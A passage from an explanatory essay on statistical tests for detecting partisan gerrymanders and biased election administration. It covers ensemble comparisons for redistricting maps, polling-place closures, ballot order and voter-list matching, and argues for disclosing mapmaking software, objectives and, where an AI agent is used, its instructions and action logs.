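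The advantage depends on how much the neutral maps vary. In Utah, almost every neutral map had a Democratic district, so a map that gave Republicans the fourth seat could not pass the test. In Alabama, many of Ford and Spiwak's race-blind maps gave Democrats no seats, so a map that did the same could pass.

Testing a map on more statistics makes it harder for a mapmaker to avoid detection. A map with an ordinary seat count can still have unusual margins, as Ohio's 2025 map did in several districts. A mapmaker could keep the margins ordinary too, but would probably have to give up some seats or make them less safe. Ratliff and colleagues' results do not show how large this loss would be, because their maps had to meet fixed limits on fairness measures rather than pass a comparison with an ensemble. Cannon and colleagues are therefore probably right about maps that maximize seats without regard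 to the test, but their argument does not cover a party that accepts slightly less than the maximum.

Small advantages also add up across states. If a party takes nine seats in each of ten states like the one above, it gains about 15 seats in total, though no single map fails the 5% test. The chance that ten neutral maps would all give it nine or more seats is one in ten billion, but a court normally considers one state's map at a time.

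Whoever writes the test can also change the baseline it uses. *S.B. 1011* compared a map with an ensemble both before and after removing the sampled maps that failed the partisan bias test. Removing those maps from the ALARM ensemble would have raised the share of maps with four Republican districts from 55% to 96%.

A test is harder to game if it uses information the mapmaker did not have, such as the results of later elections. *Implications of Distance over Redistricting Maps* (2022) proposes a test that uses no election results. The test finds the most typical map in an ensemble and measures how far the enacted map is from it. Gerrymandered maps were unusually far from the typical map, but a mapmaker could calculate that distance too.

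### Ballots, polling places and voter lists

An equivalent test for polling places would compare the official choice with other choices that meet the same stated criteria. Suppose a county has 50 polling places, half in Democratic areas and half in Republican ones, and closes ten, nine of them in Democratic areas. If officials had picked the ten at random, the chance of closing at least nine in Democratic areas would be about 0.5%.

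But the county may have considered only sites with few voters for closure. If 14 sites qualify and 12 of them are in Democratic areas, the chance rises to about 51%, and the closures look ordinary. As with the Utah ensembles, the result depends on the criterion, which someone could have picked for its effect. It therefore helps to know whether the county published its criterion before it knew which sites would close.

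Ballot order offers too few alternatives for a single decision to look suspicious. With two parties, each has a 50% chance of being listed first in a fair draw. A clerk who claims to draw the order at random but lists the same party first ten times in a row looks more suspicious, because the chance of that party winning ten fair draws is one in 1,024. But if 10,000 election offices each held ten fair draws, about ten offices would list any given party first every time. A public draw or rotation is better than trying to detect bias afterwards.

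An auditor could run every reasonable matching rule on the same voter list and see whether the official rule flags an unusually high share of one party's voters. The Wisconsin method could then show how many of those voters the rule flagged by mistake.

Comparing counties works less well for most voting rules because their effects are so small. Suppose 50 counties adopt a rule, 50 similar counties do not, and changes in county turnout have a standard deviation of three points. The comparison then has a standard error of 0.6 points. North Carolina's identification law reduced turnout among the few voters it affected, but this lowered overall turnout by only about 0.02 points. Randomly choosing which counties adopt a rule first would make the comparison fairer, but it would not make such a small effect detectable. Investigators usually have to rely on records of how legislators chose a voting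 rule to find out whether their reasons were partisan.

### Disclosing the software and its objective

The experts in the Utah case exchanged code or maps, which exposed errors their reports had not mentioned. Trende's report said that all of his simulated maps had contiguous districts, but nearly half of the maps in his main set had at least one non-contiguous district. Barber's report did not mention that his program had stopped treating Salt Lake County as a county. Chen's software is not public, but he gave it to the other side.

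Records of how officials chose a map can also show an aim that isn't visible in the map itself. Trende drew Map C by hand on a website that showed each precinct's partisan lean, although he could have hidden that information. He said the election data were too old to be useful, but Gibson was not persuaded. Trende gave legislators at least ten maps, and the leaders of the redistricting committee published five, leaving out the one he had drawn by hand with a district in northern Salt Lake County. Proposition 4 requires legislators to explain in writing why they reject a map from the state's redistricting commission. A similar requirement for drafts would have covered this choice.

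A full record of a map or rule chosen with software would include the program, its data, its objective and constraints, and the options it rejected. If an AI agent did the work, the record would also need its instructions and a log of its actions. An auditor could then rerun the search. If officials say they wanted only compact districts, but the rerun keeps finding maps that are more compact and give their party fewer seats, compactness alone does not explain their choice.

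A party could evade such an audit by drawing its map first and then choosing a neutral objective that fits it, as a state could with the aims it claims under *Callais*. A state could make this harder by requiring officials to set the objective before the census data arrive. That rule would help less with a mid-decade redraw, because officials would already have the census data and recent election results.
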